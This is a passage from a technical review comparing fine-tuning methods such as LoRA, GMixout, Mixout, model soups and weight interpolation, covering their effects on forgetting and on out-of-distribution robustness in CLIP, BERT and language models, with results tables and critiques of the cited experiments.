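A smaller study reports a much larger reduction in forgetting. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT on four language tasks in turn (RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2) and measured how far accuracy on the first three had fallen by the end. Over five seeds, it fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA at rank 8. But full fine-tuning had higher final accuracy over all four tasks, at 64.5% against 59.5%.

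These figures imply that LoRA had little to forget. Average accuracy right after training on each task, calculated by adding back the later losses on the first three tasks, was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, but LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing.

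Results on a longer sequence of six tasks support the same conclusion. LoRA's accuracy on MRPC, the paraphrase task, fell by about 37 points. Switching from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would cause a drop of about this size, because about 68% of the validation pairs are paraphrases. In a separate set of runs on the original four tasks, EWC reduced forgetting only to 15.5 points but reached a final accuracy of 67.0%, higher than either other method.

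Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to the share of weights it freezes rather than to its low rank. Forgetting was 13.2 points with 93% of BERT frozen, 5.2 with 95% frozen, and 3.1 with only the output classifier trainable. The last figure is close to LoRA's 2.6 in the same set of runs. All of these runs used the same low learning rate, so those with fewer trainable weights may also have learned less.

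### Other tasks after fine-tuning on ImageNet

The CLIP experiment by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues is a better test because they tuned each method's learning rate and all the methods learned ImageNet about equally well. The table gives fuller results from the first section's transfer test, which used five other tasks, such as recognising flowers and textures.

| Method | ImageNet, ID (%) | Five other tasks after 10 epochs (%) | Five other tasks after 30 epochs (%) |
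|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.2 | 75.4 | – |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| Random masking | 83.2 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| Mixout | 82.7 | 58.9 | 55.5 |

LoRA had the highest ImageNet score after 10 epochs and also the least forgetting, so learning less can't explain why it forgot less than the other three methods. It still lost four points relative to the pretrained model. The experiment did not run the transfer test on full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the usual loss LoRA avoids.

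LoRA and random masking trained nearly the same number of values here, 8.7 and 9.0 million, which suggests that the share of frozen weights doesn't fully explain the gap of 3.7 points between them. Low rank may help because it leaves a layer's output unchanged for many inputs. In the 768 × 3072 matrix above, A has 64 rows, so any input perpendicular to all 64 produces the same output as before. These inputs form a space of at least 3,008 dimensions. A random mask changes the layer's response in nearly every direction, though often only slightly. If flowers and textures rely on features that ImageNet training hardly uses, LoRA would tend to preserve those features. No one has tested this explanation directly.

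### New dominant directions

The strongest case against LoRA concerns the directions it does change. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) computed the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and examined the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix. They call a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every direction of the pretrained matrix is below a chosen threshold.

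Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions. LoRA produced them in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, at ranks up to 16. They disappeared at rank 2,048 in a Llama model trained on mathematics.

In RoBERTa, the number of intruder dimensions rose with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This correlation alone is weak evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, because the models were trained with different learning rates, and a high rate could increase both. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training and changed nothing else. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting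 worse.

So intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. In this example, two-thirds of the forgetting remained, and some of that may come from weaker intruder dimensions or from what was left of the strongest ones.

The number of intruder dimensions depends on the settings. Researchers commonly set α = 2r, which keeps the factor α/r at 2 for every rank. When α was fixed at 8 instead, the models reached the same accuracy on the new task but had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. With a high learning rate, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

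Intruder dimensions can also build up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each task and starting a new update for the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but as training continued, LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. This is the opposite of what Pandey found with BERT, probably because LoRA had learned the tasks properly this time, so it had more accuracy to lose.

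Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when a new dominant direction appears. For each layer, they use the singular values of the pretrained matrix to calculate a threshold θ̄. If the trained update is multiplied by a factor s, an intruder dimension should appear once s exceeds

s* = θ̄ / ((α/r)·σ₁(BA)),

where σ₁(BA) is the strength of the strongest direction in BA. A layer with s* below 1 should already contain an intruder dimension when training ends. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value on 82% of layers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every layer the median measured value did equally well. The formula's advantages are that it needs no such measurements and that it tells risky layers from safe ones.

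Full fine-tuning stays below the threshold because it spreads its update over many directions, as in the example with strengths of 12 and 1. When Xie and Alanwar compared updates of equal length, layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. The risk varied between models. At rank 256, 91% of the layers in a Mistral model had intruder dimensions after training, compared with none in an OLMo 2 model. Limiting the strongest directions in each layer, based on the thresholds, reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without lowering its score on the new task.

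Counting intruder dimensions may not be enough to judge a model. According to *VeFA* (2025), a layer with only a moderate number of them can still concentrate much of its update in those dimensions.

### Comparisons at equal accuracy on the new task

Any method that changes the model less will tend to forget less, so LoRA offers extra protection only if it forgets less than full fine-tuning when both have learned the new task equally well. Biderman and colleagues tested this by plotting performance on older skills against performance on the new one, using models trained for different lengths of time. The result depended on the training data. At equal accuracy, LoRA had forgotten less on code, but full fine-tuning had forgotten slightly less on mathematics questions. On raw mathematical text, the two had forgotten about the same amount at the scores both reached, and full fine-tuning then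 went on to higher scores.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found a clearer advantage for LoRA. They used both methods to fine-tune RoBERTa to equal accuracy on six classification tasks, and on every task the LoRA model was better at predicting text like that used in pretraining. Because accuracy was equal, underfitting can't explain this result. But they compared the methods at only one chosen setting each, which doesn't show the best that each can do.

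Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, addressed this by training with a range of learning rates and saving models along the way. They pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, and fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions and code. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on mathematics. Among the LoRA runs, higher ranks generally did better.

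Lowering the learning rate makes full fine-tuning gentler, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues this preserved more of what the model already knew than restricting the rank did. This result depends on fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining, as full fine-tuning with a different one forgot more. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. The apparent conflict therefore comes largely from how researchers choose the learning rate.

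This is good evidence that low rank isn't necessary for low forgetting, but it isn't conclusive for large models. The 7-billion-weight test covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning. Code, where LoRA did best, was tested only on GPT-2. LoRA is still useful for developers who lack the memory for full fine-tuning, or who want low forgetting without training many models to find the right learning rate.

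### Variants of LoRA

Standard LoRA has no term that pulls the update back towards zero. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds one in a method called LaLoRA. It applies EWC's penalty to the entries of A and B, pulling each entry towards its starting value more strongly the more important it is estimated to be. These estimates come from a few batches of data that stand in for the model's pretraining data. Because B starts at zero, the gradients for A are zero at the start, so in this simple form the penalty should act only on B. Holding B near zero is enough to restrain the update as long as A doesn't grow much.

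The main experiment fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics at rank 16. It measured older skills by the average score on the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. Each score is a mean over three seeds.

| Method | Older skills (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, weaker penalty | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| LaLoRA, stronger penalty | 64.9 | 24.0 |
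| LoRA with a plain distance penalty, weaker | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LoRA with a plain distance penalty, stronger | 65.7 | 18.4 |

At the stronger setting, LaLoRA preserved 4.0 points more than LoRA but scored 0.8 points lower on the new task. At the weaker setting, it preserved 2.6 points more and scored 0.5 points higher. These new-task differences may be chance, since scores varied by about two points between seeds. A plain penalty that treats all entries alike did almost as well at the weaker setting. The importance estimates helped mainly at the stronger setting, where the plain penalty lowered the new-task score by over six points.

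The stand-in data came from the same three datasets that Sliwa and colleagues used to measure forgetting. This overlap favours LaLoRA, but estimating importance from just one of the datasets also reduced forgetting on the other two.

The comparisons in the next section include three other variants. PACE multiplies the features in the added low-rank layers by random noise and trains the model to give consistent results despite the noise. SoMA starts from the weakest singular directions of the pretrained weights and trains those, leaving the strongest ones unchanged. DoRA splits each weight matrix into magnitude and direction and applies the low-rank update mainly to the direction.

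DoRA does not seem to reduce forgetting more than LoRA does. In *Least but not Last* (2026), it had almost the same accuracy as LoRA in three settings and forgot slightly more in each, for example 5.74 points against 5.45. OLoRA, which derives its starting matrices from the pretrained weights, also matched LoRA's accuracy but forgot 7.3 to 11.9 points, so the starting values can affect forgetting substantially.

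*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about DoRA. DoRA had higher task scores than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, but standard LoRA forgot the least of six methods in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the three exceptions, the learning rate that gave the best task score was unusually high, and LoRA forgot more than any other method.

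## Which method does best when they are run side by side?

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, who developed GMixout, ran the widest comparison of these methods on shared models and data. GMixout scored best on nearly every test. But when they interpolated every model halfway back to the pretrained weights θ0, most of the differences between methods on DomainNet disappeared.

### The main comparison

All runs below started from CLIP ViT-B/16 with an output layer made from caption vectors. LoRA (rank 64), random masking, Mixout and GMixout each trained about 10% of the weights at a time. The soup averaged five fully fine-tuned models. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and chose the checkpoint that did best on ID validation data. Training lasted 10 epochs on ImageNet and DomainNet and 20 on the other datasets. Scores are accuracy in per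 cent, except on iWildCam, which uses macro F1.

| Method | DomainNet, OOD | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 | 83.7 | 56.5 |
| Output layer only | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 77.0 | 56.5 |
| Moving average | 61.6 | 46.6 | 34.2 | 83.7 | 56.5 |
| Soup of five models | 65.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 84.4 | 60.0 |
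| LoRA | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Random masking | 69.4 | 47.9 | 35.2 | 83.2 | 60.5 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 82.7 | 54.4 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 82.8 | 60.7 |

GMixout has the highest OOD score in all three experiments, but its lead ranges from 2.5 points over zero-shot CLIP on DomainNet to 0.2 over random masking on ImageNet. Each ImageNet average has a sampling error of about 0.2 points from the limited number of test images alone, so GMixout and random masking are effectively tied there.

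Four methods beat zero-shot CLIP on the ImageNet average, but only because the average includes ImageNet-V2, the near-copy of ImageNet. On the other three variants, zero-shot CLIP averaged 58.2%, ahead of GMixout at 56.4%, random masking at 56.0%, LoRA at 55.2%, the soup at 55.0% and full fine-tuning at 50.7%. The methods lost accuracy on renditions and on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where every method scored below zero-shot CLIP. On sketches, most methods improved on CLIP's 46.6%, with the soup reaching 50.9% and GMixout 50.4%.

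The comparison also included several specialised methods on DomainNet and iWildCam. PACE and SoMA, the two LoRA variants designed for robustness, scored 71.5 and 71.2 on DomainNet, close behind GMixout. On iWildCam's new cameras, SoMA scored 36.2, about the same as full fine-tuning, while PACE scored only 32.3. DoRA was within half a point of ordinary LoRA on both OOD tests. Selective projection decay, which pulls a layer towards θ0 only when the training gradient allows it, scored 67.1 on DomainNet and 36.1 on iWildCam. It recovered much of the lost performance on DomainNet while losing little on iWildCam, though LoRA and random masking did better on DomainNet.

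### Strong and weak pretrained models

The ranking depends on how well CLIP does the task before fine-tuning. The next table shows each method's OOD score relative to full fine-tuning. It adds CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity.

| Method | DomainNet | ImageNet variants | iWildCam | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
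| Zero-shot CLIP | +8.6 | +2.6 | −23.7 | −24.3 |
| LoRA | +7.5 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Random masking | +7.9 | +4.0 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Mixout | +5.8 | −2.1 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Soup of five models | +3.5 | +3.5 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| GMixout | +11.1 | +4.2 | +2.0 | +4.5 |

LoRA and random masking beat full fine-tuning on the two benchmarks where zero-shot CLIP also beats it, and do slightly worse than full fine-tuning on the two where zero-shot CLIP is weak. The soup and GMixout beat full fine-tuning on all four. Both average weights, which can reduce the variance between training runs even when the pretrained model has little useful ability to preserve. On CIFAR-100-C, the soup has the highest score, at 63.0% against 62.1% for GMixout.

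LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on in-distribution data, by 3.2 points on iWildCam and 0.2 points on clean CIFAR-100, so its results on iWildCam and CIFAR-100-C do not come from a failure to learn. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that methods training only 2% to 5% as many parameters could match full fine-tuning on satellite images and a depth-estimation task, both far from the pretraining data. LoRA seems to have enough capacity for such tasks, but its low-rank restriction gives no extra robustness there.

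### Rare classes and small groups

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested how the methods handle changes in the proportions of classes or groups. In the long-tailed versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (marked LT below), common classes have far more training images than rare ones, but every class is equally common in the test set. All methods used a training loss that corrects for class frequency. The last column shows BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset.

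| Method | ImageNet-LT, all classes | ImageNet-LT, rare classes | CIFAR-100-LT, all classes | CIFAR-100-LT, rare classes | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.2 | 66.4 | 62.0 | 57.3 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.1 | 60.4 | 79.6 | 69.3 | 63.6 |
| Soup of five models | 76.0 | 65.5 | 82.1 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| LoRA | 76.7 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 58.5 |
| Random masking | 76.8 | 70.4 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
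| Mixout | 70.9 | 59.3 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 67.6 |
| GMixout | 77.0 | 70.9 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 69.0 |

On ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning makes CLIP six points worse on rare classes, while random masking makes it four points better. Rare classes have few training images, so the model has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining. GMixout is again slightly ahead of random masking, and Mixout is last among the trained models.

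The order is very different on CivilComments. Mixout beats LoRA by nine points, and both LoRA and random masking do worse than full fine-tuning. BERT cannot classify toxic comments before fine-tuning, so this is another case where LoRA and random masking do poorly when the pretrained model has no relevant skill to preserve. The lack of such a skill doesn't explain Mixout's success, though, because Mixout did badly on iWildCam. DoRA scored 64.5, six points above LoRA, although the two were nearly equal on DomainNet and iWildCam. The worst-group score may therefore vary considerably between runs, and a single experiment is weak evidence for preferring Mixout on text.

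### Training time, data and model size

After the longer ImageNet training of 30 epochs, LoRA, random masking and GMixout had nearly equal OOD averages, between 59.9% and 60.1%, and Mixout was still far behind. The test did not include full fine-tuning or soups.

Soups depend more on the amount of data than the other methods do. With 25 ImageNet images per class, the soup averaged 51.8% OOD, compared with 57.6% for LoRA, 57.3% for random masking and 58.4% for GMixout. Every method scored below zero-shot CLIP's 59.1% in this setting. With the full dataset, the soup matched LoRA. The five models in the soup probably share much of the damage from fine-tuning on very little data, so averaging them does not remove it.

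Training fewer weights seems to help with so little data. In a separate test with 16 images per class, GMixout trained 1% of the weights at a time and reached 73.4% ID accuracy and 60.3% OOD accuracy. When it trained 10% of the weights on 25 images per class, its ID accuracy was almost the same (73.5%), but its average OOD accuracy was nearly two points lower. That gap is larger than the differences between GMixout, LoRA and random masking.

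GMixout also did well on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. After fine-tuning on DomainNet's sketches, it scored 81.4% OOD, against 79.2% for the zero-shot model, 76.2% for random masking and 75.7% for LoRA. After fine-tuning on photographs, GMixout led by a smaller margin, with 76.2% against 74.7% for LoRA.

One result with a different pretrained model looks like an outlier. Starting from ImageNet-21k weights, GMixout scored 65.0% when trained on photographs, 8.6 points above the next method, but led by only 0.3 points when trained on sketches. Nothing in its design obviously explains so large a difference.

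### The same interpolation for every method

The comparisons so far tested each method's weights as trained, but weights trained with any of these methods can also be interpolated with θ0. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues moved each trained model's weights halfway back to θ0 (α = 0.5). The table shows the results after training on DomainNet's photographs and on its sketches.

| Method | Photographs: OOD before | OOD after | ID after | Sketches: OOD before | OOD after | ID after |
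|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 68.9 | 92.0 | 62.4 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Soup of five models | 64.3 | 69.9 | 92.2 | 65.9 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| LoRA | 66.5 | 69.0 | 89.0 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| Random masking | 66.8 | 69.7 | 90.6 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Mixout | 66.5 | 69.3 | 89.5 | 69.8 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| GMixout | 68.3 | 69.9 | 90.1 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.0 |

Interpolation narrows the gap between the best and worst OOD scores from 8.1 points to 1.0 on photographs and from 12.9 to 1.2 on sketches. Full fine-tuning gains far more than the other methods because it had lost the most, and it keeps more of what it learned about the target data. After interpolation, it scores about a point lower than GMixout OOD but higher ID, by 1.9 points on photographs and 4.4 on sketches.

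Interpolated full fine-tuning, which uses a single ordinary training run, also compares well with GMixout as trained, the most successful method in the main comparison. On photographs, it scores higher both OOD (68.9% against 68.3%) and ID (92.0% against 91.0%). On sketches, the OOD scores are almost equal, and interpolated full fine-tuning leads by 3.4 points ID.

LoRA loses more in-distribution accuracy than the others at α = 0.5, so a larger α might suit it better. A fairer test would vary α and compare the methods at equal in-distribution accuracy.

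Aminbeidokhti and colleagues did not interpolate their ImageNet models, but their results can be roughly compared with those of Wortsman and colleagues, who interpolated models with the same architecture. At α = 0.7, the interpolated model from Wortsman and colleagues scored 3.6 points higher than GMixout on ImageNet-R and about the same on ImageNet and ImageNet-A. The two groups' fully fine-tuned models differ by up to about three points on these datasets, so the comparison shows only that interpolation is competitive on them too.

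Mai and colleagues, who had no new method to promote, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet images per class and tested it on four ImageNet variants. Full fine-tuning reached 75.0% ID and 42.5% OOD accuracy, while LoRA reached 76.6% and 55.9%. Seven other methods that trained few parameters averaged between 54.7% and 56.9% OOD. Interpolation improved all of these methods, but full fine-tuning gained enough to overtake the others on both ID and OOD accuracy.

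Restricting weight updates during training seems to prevent much of the same damage that interpolating afterwards repairs. LoRA gains less from interpolation because it does less damage during training.

#### Interpolation on iWildCam

On iWildCam, interpolation at α = 0.5 made every method worse. OOD scores fell from 36.4 to 31.1 for full fine-tuning, from 37.6 to 32.3 for the soup, from 35.2 to 32.7 for random masking and from 38.4 to 34.2 for GMixout. LoRA lost the most, falling from 35.9 to 23.2 OOD and from 49.7 to 22.4 ID. The table labels these scores micro F1, but its zero-shot scores are identical to those in the main table, which uses macro F1, so the label is probably a mistake.

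These results conflict with those of Wortsman and colleagues, who found a clear gain on iWildCam with the same α. Their larger CLIP model may explain the difference, or a different learning rate may have left their fine-tuned weights closer to θ0. No experiment has separated these explanations.

LoRA's much larger loss may be partly due to how the interpolation was coded. The correct procedure is to halve the product BA. Halving A and B separately shrinks the update to a quarter, since (½B)(½A) = ¼BA. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues do not specify which they did.

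Checking ID data would have prevented the mistake of using α = 0.5 on iWildCam. At that setting, full fine-tuning's ID score fell by 7.9 points on iWildCam, but by only 0.3 on DomainNet's sketches, and it rose by 0.4 on DomainNet's photographs. A rule that allows the ID score to fall by at most one point would have rejected α = 0.5 on iWildCam and accepted it on DomainNet.

### ImageNet-RIB and its shared settings

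Hwang and colleagues compared different methods on ImageNet-RIB, their benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on one of eight ImageNet variants and tested on the other seven. The table gives the mean change in OOD accuracy, in percentage points, for three ViT-B/16 models, each named after its first pretraining dataset.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
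| Output layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

The soup averages the pretrained model, a fully fine-tuned model, one trained with EWC and one trained to keep its outputs close to the pretrained model's. Because a quarter of the mixture is θ0, this is equivalent to averaging the three fine-tuned models and interpolating the result with θ0 at α = 0.75. With ImageNet pretraining, this soup and plain interpolation do best, and LoRA does slightly worse than full fine-tuning on the ImageNet-1K model. With LAION-2B pretraining, the order reverses, and training only the output layer does best.

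The ranking is stable across random seeds. Hwang and colleagues ran most of the methods with three seeds and found standard errors of at most 0.4 points. The shared training settings are a bigger problem than seed variation. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both used plain gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 and 10 epochs. LoRA had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices.

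With these settings, LoRA barely learned. The ImageNet-1K model scored 66.4% on ImageNet-V2 before being fine-tuned on it. After training on those images, it scored 66.5% on them with LoRA and 96.3% with full fine-tuning. LoRA's average OOD accuracy therefore changed little mostly because the model itself changed little.

Hwang and colleagues also trained for up to 25 epochs and chose the best epoch on held-out data. LoRA's gain on the ImageNet-1K model then rose from 0.9 to 2.6 points, close to full fine-tuning's 2.8. Interpolation and the soup still led, with gains of 4.5 and 4.8 points.

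LoRA had the opposite problem when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models directly, using an output layer made from captions. The LAION-2B model's OOD average fell by 52.5 points, from 53.5% to about 1%. For OpenAI's CLIP, the reported fall of 49.2 points is larger than the starting average of 48.8%, so at least one figure must be wrong. Neither set of runs is a fair test of LoRA.

A controlled experiment on text shows how much the learning rate can affect such a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on a prompt-safety classification task, with 15 seeds each. The first test was inconclusive. When each method used a learning rate selected on validation data, LoRA rose 1.88 points to 84.45% and full fine-tuning fell 0.56 points to 84.07%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference was then within one point of zero. LoRA's standard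 deviation between seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

The optimiser also explains much of the reversal on LAION-2B. When Hwang and colleagues switched full fine-tuning to AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, its average OOD loss fell from 38.1 points to 4.8, even though the model still fitted 99.7% of its training images. They did not report results for the other methods with this optimiser. Interpolation's loss fell from 21.6 points to 2.4 when it kept only a tenth of the update, but they chose that α on the test data.

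Training only the output layer therefore probably looked best because changing the rest of the network did so much harm under those settings. Even with AdamW, though, models pretrained on web data lost more OOD accuracy than those pretrained on ImageNet.

### Training cost

The next table gives the time and memory needed to train CLIP ViT-B/16 on a consumer graphics card with 16 images per step. The figures come from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues. Standard Mixout is not in the table, but it saves no memory compared with full fine-tuning.

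| Method | Weights trained at once (millions) | Time per step (ms) | Memory (GB) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, with or without interpolation | 85.5 | 70 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Output layer only | 0.5 | 23 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Soup of five models | 85.5 | 70 | 3.2 | 5 |
| LoRA | 8.7 | 78 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Random masking | 9.0 | 112 | 2.5 | 1 |
| GMixout | 9.0 | 123 | 2.6 | 1 |

A GMixout run takes 75% longer than full fine-tuning, even though each step needs about a third less arithmetic, because graphics cards process dense matrices more efficiently than scattered entries. A soup of five models takes five times as long as full fine-tuning, unless the developer already has suitable models.

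The memory savings are small on this model but can determine which methods are feasible on a larger one. Full fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 did not fit on a 24-gigabyte card. LoRA needed 22.5 gigabytes and 690 milliseconds per step, and GMixout needed 23.2 gigabytes and 1,038 milliseconds.

MonoSoup reweights parts of a single model's update and needs no further training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues estimate that it can save about 240 hours of GPU time for a 14-billion-parameter language model if the developer would otherwise train several models for a soup. They also compared it with Model Stock, which merges two models, on six pairs of CLIP models. MonoSoup had higher ID accuracy for all six pairs but higher OOD accuracy for only two.

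### Confidence in the rankings

The group that developed GMixout ran the experiments in which it leads. They tuned its learning rate and, separately for DomainNet and iWildCam, how often it redraws its mask, but they kept LoRA's rank and the fraction of weights trained by random masking fixed. The tuning used only ID data, so it did not leak information from the test sets, but it gave GMixout an extra chance to improve.

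Aminbeidokhti and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds on DomainNet's photographs, its sketches and iWildCam, and GMixout led each time. They did not check the ImageNet, long-tailed, corruption and text results this way. An earlier version of the paper gave GMixout 37.0 on iWildCam, below the soup's 37.6, so the order of those two methods is uncertain. The tables also contain small inconsistencies, such as Mixout's OOD accuracy after training on clip art, which is 67.7% in one table and 66.9% in another.

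We can be more confident in the large differences. When CLIP already does the task well, full fine-tuning loses far more OOD accuracy than LoRA or random masking, and interpolation removes most of that difference. Mai and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments.

### Which method suits which situation?

| Situation | Method the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model already does the task well, and full fine-tuning fits in memory | One full run, then interpolation with α around 0.5 | DomainNet and ImageNet, with results from three research groups |
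| Several fully fine-tuned models already exist | A soup, then interpolation | Highest ID accuracy on DomainNet after interpolation, and OOD accuracy within a point of the best |
| Full fine-tuning does not fit in memory | GMixout, or LoRA if training time matters more | ViT-L/14 on two DomainNet styles, from GMixout's developers |
| The pretrained model does the task poorly | A soup or GMixout, with interpolation only if ID accuracy holds up | iWildCam and CIFAR-100-C, from one group |
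| There are few training images per class | Full fine-tuning with interpolation, or GMixout with about 1% of the weights trainable | One ImageNet experiment for each option |
| Some classes are rare | GMixout or random masking | Two long-tailed datasets, from one group |
| The model must also keep its skill at other tasks | LoRA | The transfer test after ImageNet training, which did not include interpolation |
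| A text classifier must work for groups of unequal size | GMixout or Mixout, tentatively | One experiment with BERT |
| Only one fine-tuned model is available, and no further training is possible | Interpolation if θ0 is good at the task, or MonoSoup followed by interpolation | CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet |

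## Is closeness to the pretrained weights what protects a model?

The methods in this report could protect a model in four main ways: by keeping the weights close to θ0, by limiting changes to the model's outputs and internal features, by making the update low-rank or sparse, or by averaging solutions that rely on different features. For forgetting, the evidence favours limiting changes to outputs and features over keeping the weights close, but the question is much more open for OOD accuracy.

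### Distance in weight space

The theoretical case for distance is that a network confined to a small region around θ0 has less freedom to fit accidents of its training data. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + K·(Σⱼ Dⱼ/Bⱼ)·(Πⱼ 2Bⱼ)/√m + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m).

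Dⱼ is the furthest that layer j may move from its pretrained weights, Bⱼ is a limit on the overall size of the layer's weights, and m is the number of training examples. K combines constants such as the number of classes. Halving every Dⱼ halves the middle term, and so does quadrupling the training data. The bound measures distance by the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of the weight matrix (the MARS norm). A second version uses Euclidean distance.

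Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, proved a related bound that grows with the sum of the squared distances between each layer's fine-tuned and pretrained weights. They found that the top layers of a fine-tuned ResNet-18 move much further than the bottom ones, so they set distance limits that increase from the bottom layer to the top. Gouk and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on photographs might need more freedom in its early layers if the new task uses paintings.

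Gouk and colleagues compared penalties with hard limits, which move a layer's weights back to the boundary whenever a training step takes them past it. The table shows each method's ID accuracy, averaged over seven small datasets, for a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Mean ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 71.4 |
| Penalty on MARS distance | 73.7 |
| Penalty on Euclidean distance (L2-SP) | 77.1 |
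| Penalty on change in features (DELTA) | 77.6 |
| Label smoothing | 78.1 |
| Hard limit on Euclidean distance | 79.8 |
| Hard limit on MARS distance | 80.9 |

Hard limits on distance from the pretrained weights worked best, but label smoothing, which softens the training labels and doesn't limit the weights, did better than L2-SP. A model can therefore gain in-distribution accuracy without an explicit limit on that distance.

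These bounds give little help with robustness. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are too loose to guarantee performance or to choose between models. The bounds also hold only when the training and test data come from the same source, so they do not cover a model fine-tuned on photographs and tested on sketches. The argument that staying close to the pretrained weights improves OOD accuracy therefore rests on experiments. Tian and colleagues cite the success of interpolation as evidence for it. But interpolation also brings the outputs and features closer to the pretrained model's, and it combines two models that make different mistakes, so any of these effects could explain its success.

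### The same function at a different distance

Distance also depends on how a network is written down. A ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Take a network with two weight matrices,

f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x).

Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 leaves f(x) the same for every x but can move the weights a long way. If both matrices have a Euclidean norm of 5, the first moves by 45 and the second by 4.5, a total distance of about 45.2. That is more than six times the norm of all the original weights together.

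*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this property to show that one can change most measures of flatness without changing what the network computes. Similarly, multiplying the query weights and biases in CLIP's attention layers by 10 and dividing the key weights and biases by 10 leaves the attention scores the same.

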